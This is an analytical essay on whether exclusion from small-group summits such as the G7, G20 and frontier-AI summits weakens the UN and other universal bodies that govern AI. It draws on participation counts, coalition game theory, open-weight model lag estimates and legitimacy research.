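# Does exclusion from small-group summits weaken the international bodies that govern AI?

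## Small-group summits, universal bodies and what "weaken" means

International AI governance consists of the agreements, principles and institutions that governments use to try to manage artificial intelligence across borders. Much of it began in meetings that only some governments could attend. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, launched its Hiroshima AI Process to work towards a common framework for governing AI. Later that year the United Kingdom invited selected governments to Bletchley Park for a summit on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. South Korea, France and India have since hosted follow-up summits. The United Nations General Assembly, where almost every state has a seat, passed two resolutions on AI in 2024, and the UN later set up its own scientific panel and dialogue on AI.

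People disagree about whether this order of events does any harm. Bissio's *Club governance*, written for the campaign network Social Watch, argues that self-selected "clubs" of governments exercise authority over everyone else and obstruct goals that all UN members have agreed, though it is about finance, tax and development rather than AI. Others think that cooperation starts in small groups and that the wider body takes over once they have produced something. Part of this disagreement is about facts, but the facts depend on the kind of group, exclusion and harm one has in mind.

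### Who gets a seat, and who decides

A small-group forum is a meeting or grouping of governments that chooses its own members and has no treaty duty to admit others. The G7 is the clearest case. According to *France's action in the G7* (French Foreign Ministry, 2025), the G7 has no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members. Each year, one of the seven countries takes the presidency, hosts the summit, provides the resources and decides which other countries to invite.

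The G20 is bigger and more varied, but it works in much the same way. South Africa's 2025 G20 presidency described the group as 19 countries plus the European Union and the African Union, with a rotating presidency and no permanent secretariat or staff. Its members account for about 85% of world GDP and two-thirds of the world's people. It still counts as a small group here because its members control who joins, and no treaty gives a country outside the G20 any claim to a seat.

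A universal body is open to every state, or nearly every state, though even the UN sets conditions for membership. The United Nations' *How a State Becomes a UN Member* explains that an applicant needs nine votes in the Security Council, and no veto from any of the five permanent members, before its application can go to the General Assembly.

The OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich economies, is harder to classify. It is a treaty organisation with a permanent staff, like the UN, but it picks its members, as the G7 does. Article 16 of its convention, cited in the Government of Latvia's *Agreement on the Terms of Accession of the Republic of Latvia* (2016), allows the OECD's governing Council to invite governments that are ready to take on the obligations of membership, but does not require it to. Romania opened negotiations in January 2022 and by October 2026 had completed 24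 of its 25 technical reviews. It still needed a unanimous Council decision to join, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Șeful OCDE a lăudat reformele României, în discuția cu Luca Niculescu*.

| Body | Members | Founding treaty | How a state gets a seat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI summit series (since 2023) | No standing membership | No | The host invites it |
| G7 | 7 countries; the EU also takes part | No | No set procedure; the presidency invites guests |
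| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | No | No set procedure; the presidency invites guests |
| OECD | 38 countries | Yes | Unanimous invitation from the members, then accession to the treaty |
| UN | 193 countries | Yes | Security Council recommendation, then a General Assembly decision |

Scholars often call the groups at the top of this table "minilateral". Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the political scientist Vincent Pouliot to reserve "multilateral" for dialogue that is inclusive, has institutions behind it and follows general principles. Bissio takes a definition from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs that better explains why people object to small groups. It says that club governance happens when a group of states explicitly governs beyond its own members. An outsider is a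 state that a forum's decisions affect but that had no seat when the forum made them. Two governments that agree on how to inspect their own power stations create no outsiders in this sense.

### The count of 2024

The most quoted figure on exclusion from AI governance comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. This panel of experts, which the UN Secretary-General set up in 2023, checked which of the UN's 193 member states were party to each of seven AI initiatives. Seven states were party to all of them, 118 to none and 68 to some. Of those 68, 44 had joined only one or two. Participation varied widely by region. All 29 states in the UN's Western European and Others Group had joined at least one initiative, as had 22 of the 23 in the Eastern European Group. But 25 of 33 states in Latin America and the Caribbean, 44 of 54 in Asia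 and the Pacific, and 48 of 54 in Africa had joined none.

The seven initiatives were these:

- the OECD's AI Principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative (2022)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
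- the Seoul ministerial declaration (2024)

The panel chose prominent initiatives that spanned several regions and were outside the UN, which excluded UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, the two General Assembly resolutions, and anything purely regional. It counted a state as a party if the state itself had endorsed the relevant text; membership in the EU or the African Union was not enough.

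Because one of the seven texts was a statement by G7 ministers, no country outside the G7 could have scored seven out of seven, and the countries with the full score are exactly the members of the G7. The figure of seven therefore mostly reflects how the panel built the list. The figure of 118 is more informative, but it doesn't measure exclusion alone. The Advisory Body notes that several of these initiatives, including the OECD principles, accept adherents from outside the founding group, though it doubts that this brings countries in fast enough. Some governments scored zero because nobody asked them to join, and others may never have applied.

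The share of countries excluded from the G20 also depends on how blocs are counted. Only 19 of the UN's 193 members hold their own seat, so nine in ten are outside. If the EU and African Union seats count for their member states, about half of the UN's members are represented.

The count stops in 2024, before the Paris and New Delhi summits, and the Advisory Body itself expected its analysis to be out of date "within months". Adding the 2025 Paris summit would lower the number of countries that belong to every initiative, since the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign its declaration. People still cite the number as current. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) repeated, a year after the original report, that just seven countries belong to all the "current" significant initiatives.

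### Never invited, half invited, removed

Most states have never been invited to a G7 summit. Exclusion ordinarily takes this form, but it is not always total. China was not invited to the 2026 summit in Évian, but President Macron of France held a virtual meeting with China's vice premier in connection with it, according to *What Does the G7 Do?* from the think tank Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

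Other states are invited to only part of a meeting. Canada invited nine guest countries to the G7 in 2025, including India, Brazil and South Africa. Guests join the leaders at the summit, but ministers and envoys, known as sherpas, negotiate the policies at earlier meetings, so a country that attends only the summit may find little left to decide. Partial invitations are easy to miscount, because the host can list a guest as a participant even if the guest sees itself as only an audience.

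Groups more rarely remove an existing member. Russia joined the G7 in 1998, making it the G8, and the other members suspended Russia in 2014 after it annexed Crimea. They met in Brussels that year instead of attending the summit planned for Sochi.

The United States holds the G20 presidency for 2026. In *America Welcomes a New G20*, US Secretary of State Rubio (2025) announced that it would not invite the South African government during its presidency, and that Poland would join instead to take its "rightful place". In November 2026 the summit's website listed 19 states for the leaders' meeting in Miami on 14 December, including Poland but not South Africa, a member since 1999, according to Mereja's *AU G20 seat* (2026).

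The G20 has no charter, so there is no way to settle whether the United States removed South Africa or just failed to invite it. South Africa's envoy in New Delhi, Anil Sooklal, insisted that no single country has the right to change the G20's makeup, according to ANI's *South Africa Envoy Criticizes US Over G20 Exclusion* (2026). That may well be the custom, but Sooklal had no rule to invoke and no court to take it to. By contrast, the United Nations' *Chapter II*, the part of the UN Charter on membership, lets the General Assembly suspend a member that is under Security Council enforcement action, if the Council recommends it. South Africa still calls itself a full member. Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026) reported that by October its ambassador to Washington was describing the matter as closed and looking ahead to the British presidency of 2027.

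The effects of removing a member from a group are hard to isolate, because removals tend to coincide with a war or diplomatic quarrel that would have damaged cooperation anyway. Removals otherwise look like the best evidence of what exclusion does, since they have a date and one can compare the years before and after.

### What weakening would look like

A universal body can lose legitimacy or effectiveness. Legitimacy here means the belief that the body has the right to make rules. Whether it deserves that belief is a separate, moral question. Effectiveness means how much the body changes what states or companies do, compared with what they would have done without it.

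The Advisory Body's warning that selective groups can undercut their own goals, such as compatible rules and global AI safety, is about harm to those groups, not to universal bodies. The UN might even gain from their failure. Oweke (2026), who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, reports in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* that many of the governments behind the UN's AI dialogue value it for its legitimacy, as the only platform open to every country. On that account, each exclusive summit makes the UN's openness more attractive. The UN's legitimacy could rise while important decisions are made elsewhere, so its legitimacy and its influence over decisions have to be scored separately.

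Evidence about legitimacy comes from statements, votes and surveys. Statements are plentiful and easy to make, and governments adjust them to circumstances. Modern Ghana's *South Africa prepared to 'take a break' from G20 after US ban* (2025) reports that the South African president's spokesman called the year out a "commercial break" but also hoped that other countries would register their displeasure. Either remark alone would mislead readers about how much the exclusion hurt.

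Voting in the General Assembly takes a little more commitment, but governments can trade their votes. Bissio cites a study of 188 countries between 1970 and 2002, which found that those with World Bank adjustment programmes and larger non-concessional loans voted with the average G7 country more often. A vote for a G7-backed resolution might therefore reflect either belief in the UN process or the influence of a loan. Researchers can ask officials or the public about their beliefs directly in surveys, but citizens' views of the UN may not match what their governments do there.

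For effectiveness there are four things to look at.

**Mandates** are the tasks that states authorise a body to carry out. They are public and dated, so a loss is visible. Oweke expects a review between October 2027 and August 2028 in which member states could expand or shut down the UN's AI work.

A body's total funding can be a misleading measure of its strength. Bissio argues that as the UN's agenda grew after the Cold War, the money to carry it out went into targeted funds outside the general budget. A body funded this way may have more money but less control over how to spend it.

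**Attendance by powerful states.** The number of countries at a summit doesn't show whether the most powerful ones attended. In 2025, 42 countries sent delegations to the G20 summit in Johannesburg, according to CFR, but the United States, the world's largest economy, boycotted it. This problem is worse for AI, because so few countries are home to the companies that build frontier models.

**Compliance** comes closest to what effectiveness means and is the hardest to observe. If a government keeps a promise it would have kept anyway, it has complied, but the body has had no effect.

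### The missing comparison

Even if the UN has achieved little on AI by some date, blaming the G7 or the AI summits requires comparing the UN's record with what it would have achieved in the same years if no small-group forum had taken up the subject, which nobody can observe.

Comparing the UN's work before and after the summits doesn't solve this problem. The Advisory Body found that international AI initiatives accelerated sharply from 2023, which it attributed to the wave of large language models that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. That shock hit the G7, the British government and the UN at roughly the same time. The General Assembly adopted its two resolutions after Hiroshima and Bletchley, but the summits could have sped the UN up, slowed it down or made no difference to its pace.

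Critics of the G7 tend to compare it with the alternative that suits their case, a successful negotiation in which everyone takes part, while its defenders assume that such a negotiation would deadlock. Older fields help somewhat, because small groups and wider bodies have worked on the same subjects for decades in finance, climate, trade, tax and nuclear control. Researchers can look there for specific cases in which a task moved from one body to another, or in which negotiators came to a universal meeting with a deal they had already made elsewhere.

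The weakness of universal bodies may also have come before the small-group summits. The G7 was deliberately informal because its founders, President Giscard d'Estaing of France and Chancellor Schmidt of West Germany, were frustrated with the formality of large international organisations, according to the Global Summitry Project's *G7 Overview*. Similarly, Kirton (2026) describes how Victor Cha, John Hamre and John Ikenberry suggested in 2025 that an enlarged G7 with a permanent secretariat could fill a void in global governance. If that void already existed, the small group is a result of the universal body's weakness. AI summits did not cause the UN's deadlocked Security Council or its funding shortfalls, both of which Oweke mentions.

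But some of the governments that find the UN inadequate also fund it and hold vetoes in it. Bissio complains that the G7 countries starved parts of the UN of support while encouraging the World Bank, where they have far more voting power, to take on the UN's work. If that is right, turning to other forums can be both a symptom and a cause of the UN's weakness, because governments that go elsewhere then have less reason to repair it. The order of events helps distinguish symptom from cause. A forum that governments turn to after years of failed talks at the UN is probably a symptom. The case for calling it a cause is stronger if they never tried the UN, or if talks there were making progress and stalled once the small group took up the subject.

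## Why fewer parties can agree sooner, and when they still need the rest

Small groups are easier to negotiate in, whatever the subject, so governments turn to them even when the UN hasn't failed them.

Each state in a group of n can disagree with n − 1 others, so counting each pair once gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might disagree. The G7's seven countries make 21 pairs, and a group of 20 makes 190. The UN convened 193 states in Geneva in July 2026 to discuss AI governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). A group of that size contains 18,528 pairs.

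The number of vetoes matters more than the number of pairs of states (18,528 among 193 states), because diplomats speak through blocs and a chair usually circulates a single draft. Suppose a text needs every state's consent, and each state has an independent 99% chance of accepting it. Seven states would all accept it 93% of the time, 20 states 82% of the time, and 193 states 14% of the time. Unanimity is more likely than this in practice because states follow their allies, and negotiators can also redraft a text until the last objector accepts it, though redrafting usually weakens the text.

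The General Assembly does not need every state to agree, because it can adopt resolutions by vote. But its resolutions on subjects like AI are recommendations, which no state has to follow.

### Choosing members by importance or by willingness

The political scientist Arild Underdal described the weakening of texts as a "law of the least ambitious program". When an agreement can bind a state only with its consent, the least willing participant determines how ambitious the agreement is. Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, saw this law at work in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. Victor proposed limiting key agreements to the most important countries.

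Victor's essay *The New Politics of Climate Change* proposed smaller groups and more flexible legal instruments as an alternative to UN talks aiming at a binding treaty for all, but he did not want to abolish the wider process. Sabel and Victor later proposed, in writing for the Stanley Center, a US policy organisation, that small groups work on narrow problems. Diplomats would in time combine the results into larger bargains under the universal 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change.

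States can also pick founders by how willing they are. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) explain why states might found an organisation with like-minded members and admit others later, in an order that depends on their preferences, a strategy they call "sequential construction". This rule differs from Victor's because the most important state may be among the least willing.

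Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains the argument with eleven states that pollute the same body of water. They range from state 1, which wants the least pollution, to state 11, which wants the most, and the members of the agreement vote by simple majority on one limit for everybody. If all eleven join, they settle on the limit that state 6, the middle state, prefers. If only states 1 to 5 join, they settle on state 3's stricter limit.

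This doesn't yet show that starting small is better, because the six states outside can pollute as much as they like. If they join later, a simple majority can move the limit back to state 6's level. The order in which states join has a lasting effect only if earlier decisions are hard to undo.

Downs and colleagues in fact assumed a two-thirds majority, and under that rule the order in which states join does matter. Suppose the states vote to tighten or loosen the limit one step at a time, where each step is some state's preferred level. If all eleven are members from the start, any change needs eight votes. Beginning from state 11's level, they tighten the limit to state 8's level and stop there, because only seven states want to go further. If states 1 to 5 start alone, a change needs four votes, and they tighten the limit to state 4's level. When the other six join, seven of the eleven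 members want a looser limit, but they need eight votes, so the limit stays at state 4's level.

A small group can leave behind a stronger rule than a universal negotiation would have produced. But in this example, the rule survives because the seven of eleven members who want to change it can't. Their inability to change it is good for the environment, but it is also what late joiners complain about.

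The example also needs a reason for state 11 to join. A state can refuse to sign, as Gilligan points out, whereas voters who lose a national election must obey the result. In the sequential strategy, the founders wait until a candidate's preferences have moved closer to their own, which may never happen for some candidates.

Gilligan's more basic objection is that the trade-off between many members and strict rules comes from assuming that everyone must adopt the same policy. Many treaties don't require this. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, set different emission levels for different members. If each state can negotiate its own level, a reluctant state can promise a little while keen ones promise a lot, so excluding the reluctant state gains nothing and loses the little it would have done. The founders of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) didn't keep any country out for being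 too protectionist. The agreement began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60% of the market economies of the time, and soon included India, one of the most protectionist states in the world.

*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, raises the possibility that a body that decides by consensus becomes less effective as it adds members, even if its original size did no harm.

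For AI, the case for exclusion depends on what governments want to agree on. If they want one common test that every dangerous model must pass, each reluctant participant can weaken the standard. There is much less reason to exclude anyone from an agreement that each country will report incidents or inspect its own developers, because some countries can promise more than others.

### When outsiders gain

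States may also stay out of an agreement because they do better outside it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied agreements that no third party can enforce, which last only if each member prefers to remain. In both of Barrett's models, such agreements can do little to improve on what states would do anyway when many countries share the resource.

A simple example, with illustrative numbers that are not Barrett's, shows the mechanism. Each state decides whether to cut its emissions. A state that cuts loses 3.5, and every state, including that one, gains 1. If k states cut, each of them ends up with k − 3.5 and each of the others with k.

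No party cuts alone, because it would lose 2.5. Each party would lose 0.5 if three cut but gain 0.5 if four did, so four is the smallest group whose members benefit.

None of the four would leave. If one did, the other three would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they would stop too, and the leaver would get 0 instead of the 0.5 it gets by staying. A fifth member would leave, because it gets 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 inside the group but would get 4 outside it, where it would benefit without contributing while the remaining four still made a profit and carried on. Exactly four states therefore cooperate, however many there are in the world.

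With 20 states, full cooperation would be worth 330, or 16.5 each. The group of four produces 66, a fifth of that, and the sixteen outsiders receive 64 of the 66. With 193 states, a group of four produces about 2% of what full cooperation would.

The group of four is stable only because the other three would stop cutting if one left. If they kept cutting, the leaver would get 3 instead of 0.5, so each of the four would want to be the one who left, and the group would collapse. If the cost of cutting rises from 3.5 to 18.5, the same reasoning gives a stable group of 19 states out of 20, but full cooperation is then worth only 30 in total, so there is little to gain. According to *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012), the consensus in the field is that stable groups are small, except possibly when the gains from cooperation are also small. The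 paper also warns that this consensus rests on particular worked examples like this one. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports that with many countries, Barrett's result still holds if there are two agreements instead of one.

Treaty drafters can partly address this by having the agreement take effect only once enough states have joined. In the original example, if the treaty required all 20 states, each would choose between 16.5 and nothing, so all of them should sign. But if one state refused, the other 19 could still get 15.5 each by going ahead without it. The holdout knows this and may doubt that the others would abandon the treaty. In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice built a model in which countries choose the threshold themselves. Only some of the countries end up joining, and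 the model offers an explanation of why most environmental agreements include such clauses.

In problems of this type, an agreement among a small group leaves the states outside it better off than before, though they may resent having had no say. A universal body that has trouble getting states to contribute would have the same trouble if the small group had never met.

### When outsiders lose

A small group can also harm the states it leaves out. In *Ruling the World*, Gruber argues that some states join international arrangements that leave them worse off than before. They join because the beneficiaries have "go-it-alone power", meaning that many of the beneficiaries would still gain if the losers opted out. Gruber applies this account to European monetary union and to NAFTA, the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico.

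In another example with invented numbers, a state's position is worth 0 before the group forms. Once the group exists, investment and trade shift towards its members, and staying outside is worth −2. Joining is worth −1, because the rules suit the founders. The state joins because −1 is better than −2. It would still prefer that the group had never formed, but it can no longer choose that.

The two examples look like this from the point of view of a state deciding whether to join:

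| Example | No group exists | It stays outside | It joins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emission cuts, with four members already | 0 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Go-it-alone power | 0 | −2 | −1 |

Membership figures can therefore mislead in both directions, because a state may refuse to join a group it is glad to have (top row) or join one it wishes did not exist (bottom row). A growing list of signatories shows that states prefer joining to being left out, but not that they consent to the rules. To find out whether they consent, one has to look at what they did before the group existed, such as asking for these rules or trying to stop them, and at whether they would dissolve the group if they could.

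Rosecrance's *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?* credits Gruber's book with new insights into why states join such institutions, but disagrees with its explanation of why institutions have become stronger and more numerous. The payoffs are also hard to observe, because a government that joins reluctantly has reasons to tell its voters that it gained, and one that joins gladly may complain to get better terms.

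*Negotiating Free Trade* (Aghion, Antràs and Helpman, 2004) models a leading country that can sign trade agreements with a few partners at a time or bargain with all countries at once. Its choice depends on how an agreement among some countries affects the others. The examples above suggest that outsiders hurt by an early deal will accept worse terms later, which gives the leading country a reason to start small, while outsiders who gain from the deal become harder to recruit.

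### Which case AI resembles

Gilligan distinguishes policies that a state can aim at particular countries from policies that it can't. A government can charge one country a higher tariff than another, but it can't limit the effects of its emissions to particular countries. AI governance includes both kinds of policy, sometimes in the same agreement. When a developer finds and removes a dangerous ability before releasing a model, people in every country are safer, whether or not their government was included, which is close to the emissions example. Chips, access to models and safety test results are more like tariffs, because governments can share them with some countries and refuse them to others. A group that controls these can leave outsiders worse off than before.

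A few countries and companies control much of what AI development depends on. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. US institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese ones 35 and everyone else 13. In several steps of the supply chain, one company holds at least 80% of the world market. Examples are ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, which makes the chips. The panel mentions the "coercive power of withdrawing compute support" from countries that depend on others for it.

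The shares reflect where known clusters are, which is not always where their owners or users are, and omit any undiscovered ones. But they are so lopsided that moderate errors wouldn't change the overall pattern. By Victor's rule of inviting the most important countries, an agreement about training the newest models needs the United States and China first, a single pair out of the 18,528. The G7 includes only the United States. The Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan, home of TSMC, would have a good claim to the next seats, but Taiwan has no seat at the UN. So the existing small groups and the UN both have the wrong membership for this purpose.

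A small share can still be a large amount. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which is nearly elevenfold every two years. If the rest of the world has about 10% of total capacity, it has roughly as much as the whole world had two years earlier. However, many countries share that capacity, and no single one could put all of it to one use.

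Countries also don't need to train a model to have one. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and then anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and modify it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far these models trail closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and it was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. The true lag may be longer, because developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

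The lag is also longer for hacking, which matters more to this argument than general ability does. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated four to seven months that July, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The estimates come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't show a trend. Epoch AI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could use security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet shipped to users to build working attacks on the browser for about $1,000 each.

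People who have a model's weights can't always run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox. Mozilla's setup for running an earlier Kimi model needed 64 or more specialised chips, and Mozilla called such models open but not runnable by most people who hold them. The best open model that fits on a single server scored noticeably lower. This gives the small group some extra time against poor or amateur users, but less against a government or criminal group that can rent a data centre.

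Together, the United States and China could slow this spread, since their companies make the leading open models. They could agree on tests that a model must pass before its weights are released. But they could do nothing about weights already released, which the AI Security Institute calls "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A deal would therefore only delay the spread, by months at current lags. The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel in 2025 and the panel's preliminary report appeared in July 2026, so even this early step took longer than any of these recent lags. Governments that plan to agree in a small group first have to start bringing in everyone else almost at once.

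### Thirty outsiders at 2% each

Once many countries can run a dangerous model, the group's safety depends on states outside it. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the least careful country determines how safe everyone is.

Suppose the members of a small group control a dangerous technology perfectly, but 30 outsiders also have it. Each outsider has a 2% chance of failing to control it, perhaps by letting criminals use it to design a pathogen. The chance that all 30 succeed is 0.98^30, or about 55%, which leaves about a 45% chance of at least one failure. To bring that chance below 5%, each outsider would have to cut its own risk from 2% to about 0.17%.

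The 2% is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure. The calculation also makes several assumptions that might be wrong.

The calculation treats the failures as independent. If all 30 states used the same model with the same flaw, they might fail together or not at all. The chance of any failure would then drop to 2%, but a failure would affect all 30 states. If no two states failed in the same period, the chance of any failure would be 60%.

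It assigns every outsider the same risk. Suppose instead that one state accounts for nearly all the danger. The group can then solve most of the problem by admitting that state, however unfriendly it is, and can safely ignore the other 29. Victor's approach works best in this situation and badly when the risk is spread evenly, because admitting a few states then leaves most of the risk outside the group.

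The 2% figure doesn't specify a time period. If it is the risk in a single year and nothing improves, the chance of at least one failure over five years is about 95%.

It also assumes that one failure is enough to hurt everyone. That might be true of a pathogen that spreads between people, but it is less true of most fraud and many cyberattacks, where the damage grows with the number of failures and defenders can limit it. In those cases, a small group that makes only its own members safer still reduces harm in proportion to its size, and the outsiders matter less.

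The members are unlikely to be perfect either. If each of seven members had a 2% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 13%. The countries that build the most capable models may well run more risk than the ones that download them later.

Joining the summit would not by itself remove an outsider's risk either. The United Nations panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models. If such a country signs a declaration and nothing else changes, its risk of failure stays at 2%. If membership brought all 30 outsiders enough training and equipment to halve their risk, the chance of at least one failure would fall from 45% to 26%. Removing the risk in 15 of them but not the other 15 would have the same effect.

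## How exclusion changes whether rules are accepted

Many countries outside a small group will eventually be able to run dangerous AI models, and their governments will have to decide whether to follow rules that others wrote. Critics of small-group forums expect that when a state has no seat, its government and public will judge the procedure unfair and trust the rules less, and will then comply less or give the wider international system less support.

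Any of these steps can fail. An outsider may not mind missing a meeting if it likes the outcome. People who think a procedure is unfair may still trust a body that solves problems, and a government may follow rules it resents because ignoring them would have worse consequences. Evidence for one step therefore isn't evidence for the whole chain, and most of the research covers the middle steps.

Some outsiders clearly resent the procedure. In 2010 Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, called the G20 a "self-appointed group" without international legitimacy, in an interview quoted in Dellmuth and Tallberg's *Communication about Procedure and Performance* (2023). Støre conceded that the G20 might be more representative than the G7, but thought its membership "still arbitrary".

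### How the G20 got its members

In 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, the G7 finance ministers created the G20, a forum of finance ministers and central bank governors, and admitted the newcomers on the ground that they were "systemically significant". *Systemically Significant States* (Viola, 2020) traces this phrase to the early 1990s, when American economists and officials used "systemic risk" for the danger that one bank's failure would bring down others. G7 ministers took up the term in May 1998, when they advised governments to bail out banks only if the risk was real. By October they had linked it to weaknesses in emerging economies, and in June 1999 they wrote of "systemically important countries".

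Nobody defined the phrase or measured it. Canada's Paul Martin and the US Treasury Secretary, Larry Summers, agreed on the list together, using what a history quoted by Viola calls "an intuitive sense". They left out Thailand, although the fall of its currency had set off the crisis and it had belonged to a 22-country group that the United States and the G7 convened in response. They also left out Spain, Sweden and Switzerland, which Viola considers large enough to damage the world economy in a crisis.

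Viola thinks the label "systemically important" was worse than arbitrary. It sounds like a compliment, but in Viola's view it ranked states, marking emerging economies as sources of risk that needed monitoring and implying that every other outsider was insignificant. The G7's wording partly supports this. In the September 1999 announcement, "we" meant the G7, and the "systemically important countries" were the ones it was inviting. The documents are weaker evidence of how the newcomers felt about the label, and the governments that competed for it evidently thought it was worth having.

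An undefined criterion makes it harder for excluded countries to qualify later, because they cannot check where they fell short. Thailand, for example, had no published threshold to compare its figures with.

But a list that two men drew up by intuition could still be sensible. Blom (2022), in *G-group legitimacy in global governance*, tests whether the G7 and G20 have "rightful membership", meaning that they include the relevant countries. Which countries are relevant depends on what the group is for, so Blom looks separately at three jobs: accommodating the most powerful economies, dealing with risks to global finance, and steering the technical bodies that write financial rules. For each job, Blom tracks different indicators from 1985 to 2019, such as GDP, bank assets or seats on those bodies.

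The G7's share of world GDP fell from 67% in 1986 to 45% in 2019, and its share of the banking sector fell from 83% to 39%. The G20's share of GDP held at about 78%, and its share of bank assets stayed above 80%. The case for including some members looks weaker, especially Argentina and South Africa, which were outside the top 20 on several indicators. But no non-member ranked above them on all the indicators for any one of the group's tasks. Blom concludes that the G7 had rightful membership when it began and that the G20 has it now.

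The evidence on steering technical bodies is partly circular, because a group that can change who sits on those bodies will eventually look like the right group to direct them. The G7 held 81% of the national seats on the Financial Stability Forum, a body that coordinates financial supervision, for its first ten years. The first G20 leaders' summit called for reform in 2008, all G20 members got seats in 2009, and by 2019 the G7's share had fallen to 36%. Blom acknowledges that the seats came after G20 membership.

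Blom measured economic weight and seats but did not ask people what they believed. The test also does not account for small states that claim a say because the rules affect them, since they will never qualify by economic weight.

By the same method, the G7 would pass on its total share of AI computing power but fail on including the top countries. Most of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters is in the United States, so the G7's share of it is much larger than its share of world GDP. But China, which has the second-largest share, is not a member.

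### What the press reported

Brandi (2019), in *Club governance and legitimacy*, comes closer to measuring beliefs by analysing how newspapers in old and rising powers reported judgements of the G7/G8 and the G20. Brandi used serious newspapers, one centre-left and one centre-right per country where possible, including *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, India's *The Hindu* and South Africa's *Mail & Guardian*. Brandi coded each judgement by who made it, whether they approved, and on what grounds. "Input" grounds are about how a forum works, such as who takes part, and "output" grounds are about what it achieves.

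Output grounds, above all effectiveness, were generally more prominent than input grounds, but input seemed to matter more to speakers from rising powers than to those from old ones. Brandi found that rising-power speakers raised problems with democratic procedure, such as a lack of participation, around 36% of the time, and other input problems, such as a lack of capability, around 17% of the time. When speakers from either group praised the G7/G8, they mostly praised its results. Speakers therefore seem more likely to criticize a forum for excluding countries than to praise one for including them.

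Membership did not guarantee approval either. The share of positive statements about the G20 seems to have fallen faster among speakers from rising powers than among those from old powers, even though India and South Africa were members throughout. Perhaps rising powers expected more from the group than it delivered, and the disappointing results eroded any goodwill created by their admission.

Editors chose which of these statements to print, and most came from people from countries that already belonged to the groups. Old powers supplied about 75% of the statements on the G7/G8 and rising powers only about 10%. For the G20, the shares were about 60% and 25%. The quotations date from 2008 to 2016, but Brandi left out 2011 to 2014 to keep the work manageable, which excluded the year the G8 suspended Russia. Most of the world's governments have no seat in either group, and they hardly feature.

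### Equal say against good results

A forum that excludes people may also fail to achieve its aims, so newspaper statements can't separate the effect of procedure from that of results. Experiments can separate them by randomly assigning people to receive different information about the same body. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. Most respondents read one sentence about an international organisation, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public. They then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. A control group rated their confidence without reading anything.

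Everyone answered about the UN on military conflict, the UN on climate change and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Pooled across the three, each of the six kinds of sentence raised confidence:

| What the sentence described | Type | Rise in confidence (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good effects on democracy within countries | Results | 0.528 |
| Efficient decision-making | Procedure | 0.460 |
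| Open decision-making | Procedure | 0.425 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | Results | 0.383 |
| Effective problem-solving | Results | 0.368 |
| Equal say in decisions | Procedure | 0.256 |

The sentences about results raised confidence by 0.43 points on average and those about procedure by 0.38, so neither kind clearly mattered more. But equal say, which excluded states lack, had the smallest effect of the six, about half the size of the largest, and it was statistically detectable only when data from the three subjects were pooled. Among procedural qualities, people seem to care more about openness and efficiency than about equal say. A small group could be efficient without admitting anyone else, and it could be more open by publishing its discussions.

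Exclusion may matter more than 0.256 suggests, because respondents read a single sentence once, and it was good news. Dellmuth and colleagues point out that people generally react more strongly to bad news. Learning that other governments have shut out one's own is bad news, but the experiment didn't test how people react to it. It also asked only about organisations that the respondents' countries already belonged to.

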